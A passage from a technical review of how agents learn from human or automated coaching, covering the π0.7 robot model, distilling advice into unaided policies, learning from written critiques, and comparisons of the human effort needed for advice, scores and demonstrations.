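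Ai and colleagues tested the model's understanding with instructions that contradicted its training data. In the data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the reverse with 12 objects. They also asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when their data showed only the opposite. π0.7 did much better than the two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, although it succeeded on the microwave task only with the generated pictures. These tests address the "open the door" problem directly, since a robot that repeats what it usually does in a familiar scene will fail them.

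The model also followed instructions much better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Across 14 scenarios, it had to carry out sequences of three to six instructions.

The coaching experiments used three kitchen tasks for which the team had collected no robot demonstrations: loading an air fryer, unloading one, and toasting a bagel. The tasks could take up to five minutes. A video in Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), shows the robot responding to a single instruction to load a sweet potato into the air fryer. After a few false starts, it does only part of the task. A person then coaches it with instructions such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" and "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand", and it does much better.

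Coaching π0.7 worked far better than coaching π0.5 or π0.6, which did very poorly on these tasks. Adding generated pictures improved π0.7's results further. Ai and colleagues attribute the earlier models' failure to not being able to follow the coach's instructions. This explanation fits the other tests, but π0.7 also had different training data and a memory of recent camera images, so the comparison doesn't show how much better language-following helped. A separate experiment suggests that varied data mattered. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks reduced performance on short, unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

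### From a coach's instructions to an automatic coach

The team then used the recorded coaching to train a *high-level policy*, a version of π0.7 that produces instructions instead of movements. It receives the robot's observations, the overall task and the earlier instructions, and predicts what the coach would say next. The original π0.7 still follows each instruction, but the instructions now come from the high-level policy instead of a person. The team collected no new demonstrations to train this system.

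They tested this system on five tasks, scoring each attempt by the points earned for completing parts of it:

| Task | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | 4 | Opening it, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in, closing the fryer |
| Unloading an air fryer | 2 | Picking up all the food, putting it all on a plate |
| Toasting a bagel | 7 | Opening the toaster oven, inserting the bagel, closing the oven, turning the knob, fetching a plate, taking out the toast, serving it |
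| Scooping rice into a cooker | 3 | Picking up the scoop, scooping rice, pouring it in |
| Moving food from microwave to fridge | 6 | Opening and closing both doors, taking out the plate, putting it in the fridge |

On all five, the automatic system roughly matched the results of live coaching. This is a strong result because a person taught the robot to do a complete task using only words. But the points measure progress, so a robot that does everything except close the air fryer scores 75%. The high-level policy learned only which instruction to give and when, so if the robot tends to drop the potato under live coaching, copying the coach's words won't improve its grip.

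Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. "Unseen" means that they did not deliberately collect data for the task, but the dataset is so large that it may contain related skills under another label or as part of a different task. They did exclude rollouts by earlier models on the tasks they used to test generalisation.

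Physical Intelligence searched the training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, as well as related recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot data. The company considers these quite different from the task in the experiment. But according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. This makes the air fryer weaker evidence that the model can invent new behaviour. It weakens the case for coaching less, because the model had the same training data when it failed to finish the task alone, and coaching only requires the robot to find the right movement when asked.

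### Who pays for grounding

Pretraining greatly reduces what a coach has to teach, but it also requires human work. People demonstrated many of the tasks, and annotators described the steps and marked mistakes. Developers can do this once and use the result for many tasks, so someone who wants to teach the robot to use a toaster doesn't first have to teach it what "open" means. The claim that grounding can take a manageable amount of effort is therefore much stronger for coaches in 2026 than it was in 2021, provided they have access to a suitable model and their task is not too far from its training data.

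The coach may still have to learn how to speak to the robot. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, describes an early air fryer experiment. The robot succeeded only 5% of the time at first, but 95% of the time after about half an hour spent refining how the task was explained. Shi blamed the early failures on the team's instructions. This is an anecdote about one task, but it suggests that a coach can mistake a badly worded instruction for a missing skill.

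*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) presents a method for automating the search for better wording. It leaves the robot's model unchanged and looks for edits to an instruction that produce the desired behaviour. A second policy then learns from the successful edits and adjusts the instructions as the robot works. Unlike the 2021 experiments, which trained the agent to understand the coach, this method trains the source of the advice to suit the agent.

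## How advised behaviour becomes unaided skill

A better adviser doesn't make the agent better at working alone. In *AdviSD* (2026), one language model learns to advise a second model whose parameters never change. Before each of the second model's responses, the adviser either writes some advice or abstains. This is useful when nobody can retrain the second model, but the second model will always need the adviser. π0.7 also continues to need its automatic coach, although a person no longer has to do the coaching.

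*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies verbal feedback partly by how long its effect lasts. If a user tells a model that the third step of its solution is wrong, the model may correct that solution and then make the same mistake for someone else. The effect lasts only if training turns the feedback into changes in the model's parameters. The argument for coaching depends on finding a way to do this, because its last premise is that advised behaviour can continue after the coach has gone.

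### Copying the advised policy

Watkins and colleagues use a method they call *advice distillation*. A coach guides the advised policy q through a new task, and the unaided policy π trains on the resulting rollouts with the advice left out:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,\, a,\, \tau)\, \in\, D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, \tau)$$

Here D is the set of coached rollouts and θ is the parameters of π. This is behavioural cloning with the advised policy as the demonstrator. Bootstrapping works the same way, except that the new policy receives a different form of advice instead of none.

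Suppose the coach says "three up and one to the right" at a junction in the maze, and the advised policy makes the four moves. The recording pairs each cell with the move made there. π trains on these pairs without the coach's words, so it can predict the moves only from the cell, the walls and the goal. It therefore learns to go up at that junction when it is heading for that goal.

The unaided policy also copies the advised policy's mistakes, and the objective contains no reward to correct them. In two of the smaller Ant Mazes, distillation did much better than reinforcement learning at first but levelled off short of full success, while reinforcement learning became almost perfect after a million rewards. One partial remedy is to discard failed attempts before training, as Watkins and colleagues did when people coached the agents.

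Another experiment removed the coach but kept the advice. A second policy learned to predict what the coach would say, and the advised policy followed its predictions. In a ten-by-ten Point Maze with offset waypoints as advice, this succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 96% for an unaided policy. With exact directions, the figures were 94% and 84%. However, the agent could not learn to predict more complex forms of advice well enough to succeed even on the training tasks. The high-level policy for π0.7 has the same design, and its success with spoken instructions suggests that a large pretrained model can overcome this problem.

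### Advice added after the rollout

Live coaching keeps the agent on good routes, so the unaided policy sees few of the states that its own mistakes will lead to. The after-the-fact variant addresses this in three steps:

1. The unaided policy attempts the task alone, starting with no training at all.
2. The coach looks at the recording and adds advice at several points.
3. The advised policy chooses an action for every recorded state, using the coach's advice, and the unaided policy trains on those actions.

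The objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,\, c,\, \tau)\, \in\, D} \mathbb{E}_{a^* \sim q(\cdot \mid s, \tau, c)}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, \tau)\bigr]$$

The states in D now come from π, and the target a\* is the action that q would take with advice c, whatever the agent did. If the agent wandered into a side passage and stayed there, the coach might add "two down". The advised policy q then supplies the moves that lead out, and π learns them. This is DAgger, except that the person gives the destination and the advised policy gives the actions.

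Watkins and colleagues used offset waypoints to compare live advice with advice given afterwards on recordings of the agent. Advice on recordings did as well as live advice or better in Point Maze and Ant Maze, but worse in BabyAI. The researchers do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that BabyAI tasks often have stages. Until an agent picks up the key, its recordings contain no state in which the coach could advise it to unlock the door. In a maze, even a lost agent passes through cells from which it will later need to find its way.

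The variant lets the coach work at a convenient time, but not give all the advice in one session. Each round of training changes where the agent goes, so the coach has to advise on new recordings.

### Learning from written critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study a similar problem in language models. A model with eight billion parameters answers a question, a much larger model writes a critique, and the small model answers again after reading it. The critiques are available only in training, so the aim is to improve the first answer:

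$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[R(x_0, y)\right]$$

The question x₀ comes from a distribution μ, and R is the reward, between 0 and 1, for answer y. Song and colleagues call this the *single-turn objective*, which corresponds to the unaided policy's expected return in coaching.

The critiques come after an attempt and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect, so the method is close to evaluative feedback. But they also include hints for the next attempt, and some give much more than a hint. In one example, the model wrongly answered that there was no route across a small grid. The critique listed every cell on a route to the destination, which is nearly a demonstration. The results therefore show what a model can learn from helpful text in general, not only from judgements of its work.

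The obvious way to train on such exchanges is ordinary *multi-turn* reinforcement learning, which maximises the total reward for both answers. This greatly improved the revised answers, but on most tasks the first answers were no better than after training on rewards alone. This is because the critique appears only in the prompt for the second answer, so rewarding a revised answer makes it more likely *after that critique*. The model writes its first answer before it sees a critique, so it learns how to write that answer directly only from that answer's reward. Because the model uses the same parameters for both answers, learning to revise could also improve its first answers, but it usually helped little.

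Song and colleagues tested two methods that aim at the first answer directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training:

| Task | First answer, rewards only | First answer, multi-turn | Revised answer, multi-turn | First answer, self-distillation | First answer, feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
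| Shortest Path (finding a route across a grid) | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix (finding the distance from each cell to the nearest zero) | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Multi-turn training improved the first answer only on Binary Matrix. The untrained model solved 0.1% of these problems, so a model trained on rewards alone had almost no successes to learn from. Critiques may have helped the multi-turn model find a procedure that works on every grid, which it could then use in its first answer.

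The gains are much smaller in mathematics than on the puzzles. Critiques helped the model revise its answers to MATH500 problems, but most of that improvement did not carry over to its first answers. In one mathematics training example, the critique pointed out an addition mistake, which fixes that answer but teaches the model little about other problems.

#### Self-distillation

The first method, *self-distillation*, trains the model to give the revised answer y₁ in response to the original question, without the critique. The parameters move in the direction

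$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right], \qquad A(y_1) = R(x_0, y_1) - b$$

This has the same form as the update in the COACH algorithm for learning from scores, with A in place of the person's score. The *baseline* b is the reward that the answer has to exceed. Without a baseline, the model would copy the correct revised answers and learn nothing from the wrong ones. Song and colleagues also tried training without a baseline, and it did worse.

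The choice of baseline turns out to be very important. In the experiments, the model answers each question eight times. A common choice for b is the average reward of the eight revised answers. But if all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and A is zero for each of them. The same happens if all eight are wrong. With a success rate of p and groups of N, the probability of a zero update is

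$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

If critiques raise the success rate of the second attempt to 95%, the chance that eight independent second attempts all succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At a 99% success rate, it is about 92%. The model learns less from critiques as they become more effective.

Self-distillation avoids this by using the average reward of the *first* answers as the baseline. If two of the eight first answers were correct, b is 0.25, and every correct revised answer has an A of 0.75. The updates become small only as the first answers approach the accuracy of the revised ones. In tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, this baseline did considerably better than the usual one.

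The unaided model would seldom have written the revised answers, so they are off-policy data for it. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio between the answer's probability without the critique and its probability with it. Small differences at each word multiply into an enormous one over a long answer. On a set of competition problems, the average logarithm of the ratio had a magnitude of 142, equivalent to a factor of about 10⁶². Song and colleagues found that training was more stable without the correction, even though leaving it out biases the updates.

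#### Feedback prediction

In the second method, the model goes through multi-turn training and also learns to write the critique itself. It minimises −log p(c | x, y), where x is the question, y is its own answer and c is the larger model's critique. This lets it learn from every wrong answer, even when all eight attempts at a puzzle fail and rewards alone would teach it nothing. The model solved 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles at the start of training, so all eight attempts would fail about 62% of the time if the puzzles were equally hard.

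Predicting critiques gave the best results on all the puzzles and on MATH500, whereas predicting advice had helped only slightly in the experiments by Watkins and colleagues. This may be partly because a critique explains an error in the same language that the model uses to reason, while a predicted waypoint is a pair of coordinates. The trained model can also criticise and revise its own answers when no critic is available. This improved its results further, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

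Song and colleagues checked whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did much worse. This supports the claim that a model can learn more from written feedback than from a score, at least when a much larger model writes the feedback.

#### Tasks without a correct answer

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to imitating people, for example by playing a character or negotiating a sale. The model's drafts and revised answers are compared in the same group, and the model learns to produce the better ones without feedback. Across ten tasks, its average score rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for training on rewards alone. It outperformed reward-only training on eight of the ten. With about 100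 test examples per task, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The method also preserved the model's ability to keep secrets in conversation, which reward-only training made worse. In a combined score, better results elsewhere can hide a leaked secret, whereas a critique can address the leak separately. Sun and colleagues also kept training the model to use feedback well. Without this training, the revised answers' advantage over the drafts grew at first and then shrank, so the model had less to learn from the revisions.

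### CoachSI: a coach that names the next step

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, test distillation on a simulated kitchen robot that receives advice during the task. The robot uses a *world action model*, in which a video component predicts what the cameras will see next and an action component uses that prediction to choose movements. The model already succeeds at 79.2% of single-skill tasks, such as opening a cabinet, but often gets stuck on tasks that combine several skills.

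The coach is a vision-language model that has not been trained for coaching. Before each short burst of movement, it selects the first unfinished step from a list prepared for the task. The list for warming a croissant has two steps, putting the croissant in the pan and turning on the burner. The selected step replaces the robot's original instruction, but the coach never chooses the movements themselves.

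#### Whether the next step gets the robot moving

Tao and colleagues first collected 500 situations in which a robot controlled by either the world action model or a vision-language-action model had made no progress for 320 time steps. They then restarted the simulation from each situation with different instructions. With the original instruction, 97% of the attempts made no progress for another 320 time steps. When a program with access to the simulator supplied the correct next step as the instruction, the robots completed that step 4.6 times as often.

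Two controls show that the content of the instruction mattered. Rewording the original instruction made no clear difference, and the robots were less likely to finish the task when the new instruction named the wrong step than when they kept the original one.

Tao and colleagues conclude that a robot in this situation has the skill it needs and lacks only knowledge of the next step. Their figures support this for a minority of cases. A 4.6-fold increase that adds 10.5 percentage points implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so even with the correct instruction, the robot failed to complete the step within 320 time steps in about 87% of attempts. It may be in an awkward position from which its usual skill doesn't work, or it may need more time.

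#### From coached successes to an unaided policy

Next, the coach guided the world action model through 18 multi-step tasks. Tao and colleagues kept the 694 successful rollouts and replaced each of the coach's instructions with the original instruction for the whole task, which serves the same purpose as leaving the advice out. In the edited recording, the robot receives only the instruction "warm the croissant" and carries out both steps.

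They then trained the model further on a mixture of data. Four fifths of it was always human demonstrations. The remaining fifth came from more demonstrations, from the robot's own unaided successes, or from coached successes, in equal amounts for each task. The final test used 1,080 attempts in kitchens that were not in the data from practice:

| Policy | Coach present in the test | Success rate |
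|---|---|---|
| Original policy | No | 47.4% |
| Original policy with the coach | Yes | 41.9% |
| Trained further with more human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| Trained further on its own successes | No | 51.9% |
| Trained further on successes with a coach that saw camera images | No | 56.8% |
| Trained further on successes with a coach that read the simulator's state | No | 59.3% |

The best coached policy beat the policy trained on its own successes by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.7). When Tao and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, the average advantage over the two runs was 5.5 points, which implies about 3.7 in the second run. Coaching helped both times, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison with demonstrations is limited because the policy had already trained on the benchmark's human demonstrations, so more of them may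 have added little. The study also did not test takeovers at the points where the robot got stuck.

The coached data was valuable because of the situations it covered. Although the robot succeeded more often alone than with the coach (794 times against 694 from the same starting positions), about a third of the coached successes came from positions where the robot had failed alone. Tasks with more of these new successes also tended to improve more in the final test. In the most extreme case, success at filling a kettle rose from 18.3% to 70.0%.

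Replacing the instructions was just as important. When the recordings kept the coach's step-by-step instructions, the success rate was 51.7%, about the same as without a coach. The robot could already turn on the burner when told to, but it had to learn to do this when given only the instruction for the whole task.

Relabelling can also use failures. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision-language model watches a failed rollout and describes what the robot did achieve, and the description becomes the rollout's new instruction. On a real robot arm, this raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 rollouts, compared with 22% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs no coach during the rollout, but the robot has to stumble on useful behaviour by itself.

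#### Why the coach did worse when it stayed

Keeping the coach during the test lowered the original policy's success rate from 47.4% to 41.9%. With the coach, the robot completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone, which by itself would have raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points. Since the rate fell, the robot must also have failed with the coach in roughly 43% of the episodes it had completed alone. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since the robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same position, but a coach can clearly cause harm by interrupting a robot that is already doing well.

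Training on the coached rollouts avoided this harm because Tao and colleagues discarded every failure. The final policy was trained on attempts the coach had rescued but not on those it had spoiled. A student can therefore do much better alone than it did with its coach, provided the successful attempts can be identified. A simulator can do this automatically, but in a real kitchen a person or another model would have to check.

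#### What the robot learned

This training changed only the video component. The action component, which turns predictions into movements, stayed frozen. This is good evidence that coaching taught the robot what should happen next, rather than how to grip a mug or turn a knob. In the final test, the coached policy completed a first step within 320 time steps in 41.5% of attempts, compared with 23.9% for the original policy.

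The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the action component takes information from the video component. Changes in the video component can therefore alter the robot's movements, so the robot may also have become better at carrying out some steps. Either way, the method depends on skills the robot already has, because without them there would be no successful rollouts to copy.

No person coached the robot in these experiments. The best result, and all the tests of which parts of the method mattered, used a coach that read the simulator's written description of the objects and the robot. When the coach had only camera images, coaching beat training on the robot's own successes by 4.8 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 9.5). A person watching the robot would also have to rely on sight, so this figure is more relevant to human coaching.

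### Testing for dependence

An agent that does well alone may still do much better with its coach. Testing the same agent on the same tasks with and without the coach measures how much it depends on advice.

In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to do alone what it first did with advice from a stronger model. The tasks include coding, shopping and building web pages. The student decides when to ask for advice and what to say, and the adviser replies in text without acting. When an attempt with advice succeeds, the system stores a full record of it, including the conversation. The student later tries the same task alone. For each word it writes, training compares the probability the student gave that word with the probability it gives when the stored record is in its prompt. Training encourages the words that the record makes more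 likely and discourages the others. As in after-the-fact coaching, the student learns from situations that it reached alone. It also learns from the tasks' ordinary rewards.

| Student | Average score with adviser | Average score alone | Loss when the adviser leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1 | 45.3 | 9.8 |
| Trained with the adviser and rewards, without distillation | 62.4 | 47.5 | 14.9 |
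| Trained with distillation as well | 61.4 | 59.8 | 1.6 |

Practising with an adviser made the student more dependent on it. Without distillation, the student improved by 7.3 points when it had advice but by 2.2 when it worked alone. A student trained on rewards without an adviser reached 54.2 alone, so practising with advice was worse than having none unless distillation followed. This is the same problem that Song and colleagues found with multi-turn training, in a setting where the advice comes during the task.

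The loss of 1.6 points shows that the final student hardly needs its adviser, but not that it has learned everything the adviser could teach. The student scores 61.4 with advice, far below the 80.7 the adviser scores when it does the tasks itself, so the student may be getting little out of the advice still available.

Some dependence is impossible to remove. If the goal is behind a random one of two doors and only the coach knows which, the advised policy goes left half the time and right half the time. Without advice, the best that π can do is to give each door a probability of 50%. Its loss at that step will be ln 2, or 0.69, however long it trains. *DemoPSD* (2026) presents the general condition for language models:

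$$I(y_t;\, y^* \mid x,\, y_{<t}) > 0$$

Here x is the question, y\* is the information that only the teacher has, y_{<t} is the text so far, and y_t is the next word. The *mutual information* I measures how much knowing y\* reduces uncertainty about the teacher's next word. In the example with the doors, it is also 0.69. Whenever it is above zero, a student without y\* can't fully match the teacher, however large its network.

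Trying to match the teacher anyway can do damage. If training repeats the same mazes, each with the goal behind the same door, the network may memorise the door for each maze. It will then appear to have learned the task until it is given a new maze. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this kind of self-distillation in mathematics, where the hidden information is often a full solution. They warn that revealing too much can teach the student shortcuts that won't be available later. It can also worsen *collapse*, in which the model loses much of the variety in its reasoning. They cite accuracy losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. Coaching is less risky when the coach points out the next turning on a map that the agent can also see, because the agent could have worked out the turning for itself.

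A coach can also limit dependence by helping only when the agent is stuck. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule for language models that have a reference solution available in training. The model first attempts a question several times without help. It receives a hint only if every attempt earns the same reward, because ordinary reinforcement learning then has no differences in reward to learn from. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time. A hint that raises the success rate to 20% reduces this to 17%. Once the model's unaided attempts include both successes and failures, the hints stop and it practises without them, as it will have to work after training.

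## How much human work each scheme takes

Coaching an agent may take longer than demonstrating the task, even if the agent no longer needs its coach after training. The argument for coaching depends on the assumption that giving advice takes a person little more effort than giving a score, while giving the agent much more to learn from. Researchers have tested this by counting a supervisor's inputs and by watching people teach.

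### Counting the information

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, use this to compare advice with scores. Naming one of eight actions conveys up to three bits, while "correct" or "incorrect" conveys up to one. For the 20-move route through the eight-by-eight maze, the limits are:

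| Help | Inputs | Maximum bits per input | Maximum bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration (one of four moves at each step) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| A right-or-wrong mark for every move | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| One mark for success or failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four waypoints (each one of 64 cells) | 4 | 6 | 24 |

A waypoint can therefore convey six times as much as a mark and three times as much as a demonstrated move.

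The real figures are often lower, because an input that the agent could have predicted tells it nothing new. In a corridor with only one way forward, an agent that already knows not to turn back learns nothing from a demonstrated move. A mark is worth a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in a mark is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

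At a success rate of 1%, this is 0.08 bits, so a person would have to mark about 12 attempts to convey one bit.

Information can also be new to the agent but useless. "Go to row 4, column 6" carries six bits whether that cell is on the route or in a dead end. An agent that can't interpret coordinates gains nothing from it. The number of bits is therefore only an upper limit on how useful an input can be.

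The waypoints take less human work in total than the demonstration, though both can produce the same 20 moves. The agent works out the five or so moves to each waypoint from what it learned during grounding. Advice takes little human work at this stage partly because someone has already taught the agent to follow it.

Spoken advice can be informative and still omit details the robot needs. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how the owner likes the jars arranged. A single demonstration on the same robot would show exactly how to move at every instant. Such details matter little in a maze, where any path to the waypoint will do. Advice is the better use of a person's effort unless they care how the agent carries it out, in which case a demonstration is better.

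### Advice units

Watkins and colleagues measure human effort in *advice units*, counting one unit each time a supervisor supplies anything. A demonstration takes one unit per step, as does a reward given at every step, while a waypoint takes one unit however many steps the agent needs to reach it. They prefer this to counting the agent's steps because the supervisor's time is usually the main cost of training in the real world.

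In Point Maze, coaching with offset waypoints needed an eighth as many units as demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with a reward at every step. These totals cover four test mazes and include grounding. The advantage over reinforcement learning may be larger, because those runs ended before the agents had matched the success rates of the other methods. In one of the BabyAI tests, the agent sometimes misinterpreted high-level advice, and demonstrations were as efficient as coaching.

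Whether coaching saves effort overall depends on how many tasks share the cost of grounding. Suppose grounding takes G units, and each new task then takes c units to coach or d units to demonstrate. Coaching N tasks costs G + Nc, and demonstrating them costs Nd. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{G}{d - c}$$

For example, if grounding takes 3,000 units of work, coaching a task takes 250 and demonstrating it takes 1,000, the two schemes take the same total work for four tasks, and coaching takes less for any more than that. If coaching a task takes as much work as demonstrating it, coaching always takes more in total because of the grounding.

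Watkins and colleagues report that grounding became worthwhile in Point Maze with only four test mazes. Four is the number they tested, and their totals imply that fewer would have been enough. If demonstrations took an average of d units per maze, coaching took an eighth of 4d, or half of d, for all four mazes and grounding together. Grounding alone therefore took at most half as much work as demonstrating one average maze, and would have been worthwhile within the first. For the four-legged robot, Watkins and colleagues say that grounding may need many more tasks than the three they tested to become worthwhile.

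The totals also leave out the work of finding a good form of advice. The eightfold saving is for the best form, and the designers had to try several to find it.

### What advice units leave out

Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that units don't all take the same effort. A person can give a mark or a waypoint quickly, but advice in words takes a bit longer. A person may find it difficult to give accurate rewards at every step, however much time they have.

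The amount of human work also varies within a single type of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) had ten people teach an agent to control five soldiers in a battle game. People watched a recording, scrolled back and forth, and marked possible actions as good or bad, because the game was too fast to score live and the soldiers were too hard to control for demonstrations. In hour-long sessions that included the agent's own practice, four of the users gave between 33 and 115 marks each. They averaged about one mark every half a minute to two minutes of the session, whereas a person scoring a live agent may press a key every second.

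Those marks were slow to give, but they helped the agent a great deal. In one later simulation, Judah and colleagues trained an agent with half of the 33 marks from one user. After 100 practice battles, its best policy had a value of 99.4, compared with −79.2 for an agent trained without any marks. But users could mark an action as good even if the agent hadn't taken it, so some of the marks may have shown the agent a better alternative, as a correction does.

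An eightfold saving in units saves time only if a piece of advice takes less than eight times as long to give as a demonstrated action. Advice can easily take longer than that, because people don't choose the actions in a demonstration one at a time. A 200-second demonstration for the robot arms trained with Recap counts as 10,000 units, one for each set of joint positions, while ten spoken instructions for the same task count as ten. Coaching then takes a thousandth as many units, but if the coached attempt also lasts 200 seconds and the coach has to watch all of it, the two methods take the same amount of time.

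The comparison with reinforcement learning has a different problem, because it assumes that a person gives every reward. Reinforcement learning overtook coaching in two of the Ant Mazes with a million rewards, which would take a person 278 hours to give at one per second. However, a program can check whether a simulated robot has reached its goal, and the rewards then take almost no human time. In a real kitchen, someone might have to spend weeks installing sensors and arranging for the robot to reset the scene after each attempt. Watkins and colleagues say they have no clear way to compare coaching with this kind of preparation.

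The researchers had to adjust each method separately, choosing a form of advice for coaching, an amount of noise to add to the demonstrations for behavioural cloning, and a reward function for reinforcement learning. They tried to give every method a fair chance, but they aren't sure what a fair comparison would be.

### Thirty minutes of human coaching

To check whether advice units reflect real effort, Watkins and colleagues also had people teach the agents for 30 minutes each. The volunteers were all researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and they practised until they felt comfortable with the controls. The coaches gave waypoints by clicking on the screen.

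In BabyAI, the agent had to fetch a key and open a locked door, which it had never encountered in training. Three people coached it and three gave demonstrations with the arrow keys. The coached agents succeeded slightly less often on average than the agents trained on demonstrations, and their results varied more. In Ant Maze, where demonstrations were impossible, two people coached the four-legged robot. After half an hour of coaching, it did about as well as an agent trained by reinforcement learning on 3,000 more advice units from a program.

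With two or three people per condition, these results are only suggestive, as Watkins and colleagues say. Several coaches complained that the click-and-scroll interface was hard to get used to, while the demonstrators already knew how to use arrow keys. But the coaches also had a head start that the 30 minutes don't include, since a program had already taught the agents to follow advice, and coaching still didn't beat demonstrations.

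It is hard for coaching to improve on demonstrations in BabyAI, because the agent has only a few possible actions, each with its own key, which makes demonstrating about as easy as it can be. Demonstrations are impractical for the four-legged robot, because a person can see where it should go but can't operate its legs. The trials support using coaching where demonstrations are impractical, but give no reason to prefer it where they are easy.

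Watkins and colleagues accept that their method still takes a lot of human effort. To reduce it, they suggest letting the agent discover basic skills before coaching starts, giving most of the advice on recordings, advising only when the agent is uncertain, and alternating coaching with unsupervised practice.

### Demonstrations compared with scores

Larger studies have compared the schemes in pairs. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) asked 16 computer science undergraduates to train agents by demonstration and by live scores. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and Mountain Car, the car-in-a-valley task from the TAMER experiments. Both kinds of agent used the same simple learning method, which based each decision on the most similar examples in the training data.

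Demonstrations produced better agents on both tasks. They also produced better performance during the training sessions, when the student was in control instead of an untrained agent. Knox and colleagues did no significance tests because the sample was small, and they found signs that the advantage depended on the conditions:

- **Order.** Most students happened to give scores first (14 of 16 on the pole task and nine of 13 on Mountain Car). When each method came second, there was almost no difference between them.
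- **Instructions.** After 11 students had finished, the researchers began telling people to give scores frequently. Agents trained on scores improved, although so did those trained on demonstrations.
- **Preparation.** In an earlier Mountain Car study by Knox and Stone, the trainers were better prepared and had high scores to beat. Their agents did nearly as well during training as the students did when demonstrating.

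Knox and colleagues conclude that people need more preparation to score an agent's behavior well than to demonstrate a task. Students already knew how to steer with keys from playing video games, but had never trained an agent with "reward" and "punish" buttons. The researchers also suspect that someone new to a task can learn a good strategy more easily by controlling the agent than by scoring it. Even if scoring takes less skill than demonstrating, the scorer still has to know what a good attempt looks like.

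Counting advice units can also overstate the work in a demonstration. In this study, the agent repeated its last action until the student pressed another key, so one key press could cover many steps. The rule that Watkins and colleagues use would count each of those steps as a separate unit.

### Scores compared with advice

Bignold and colleagues also used Mountain Car, with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. Ten agreed or disagreed with the agent's last action, and ten told the agent whether to accelerate left or right next. They had half a second to respond at each step, but they could change this limit or choose not to respond. The researchers had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand.

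The advisers were right almost twice as often as the scorers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). Since the advisers can't have been right more than 100% of the time, the scorers can't have been right much more than half the time, which is about what they would have achieved by pressing keys at random. The advisers also gave input on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and used almost twice as large a share of their opportunities (p = 0.11). The last difference isn't significant by the usual standard of 0.05. Bignold and colleagues count it as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of one of their other results.

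The study suggests that the scorers' poor accuracy was mostly due to timing. The car should usually keep accelerating in the direction it is moving, so "right" is usually still good advice a step late. An untrained agent, however, keeps changing its action, so a late "disagree" may apply to a different action from the one the person meant. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, since the advisers made most of theirs in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the scorers' errors had no obvious pattern. TAMER reduces the problem by spreading a score over several recent actions, which this system did not do. The study is therefore strong evidence against attaching quick scores to single actions, but weaker evidence against scoring in general.

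The researchers also gave both groups the solution, so the comparison leaves out what may be the largest part of the work of giving advice. A real coach has to know the solution or work it out. Before training began, the scorers reported understanding the task slightly better than the advisers did (p = 0.054), which may mean that scoring is easier to explain.

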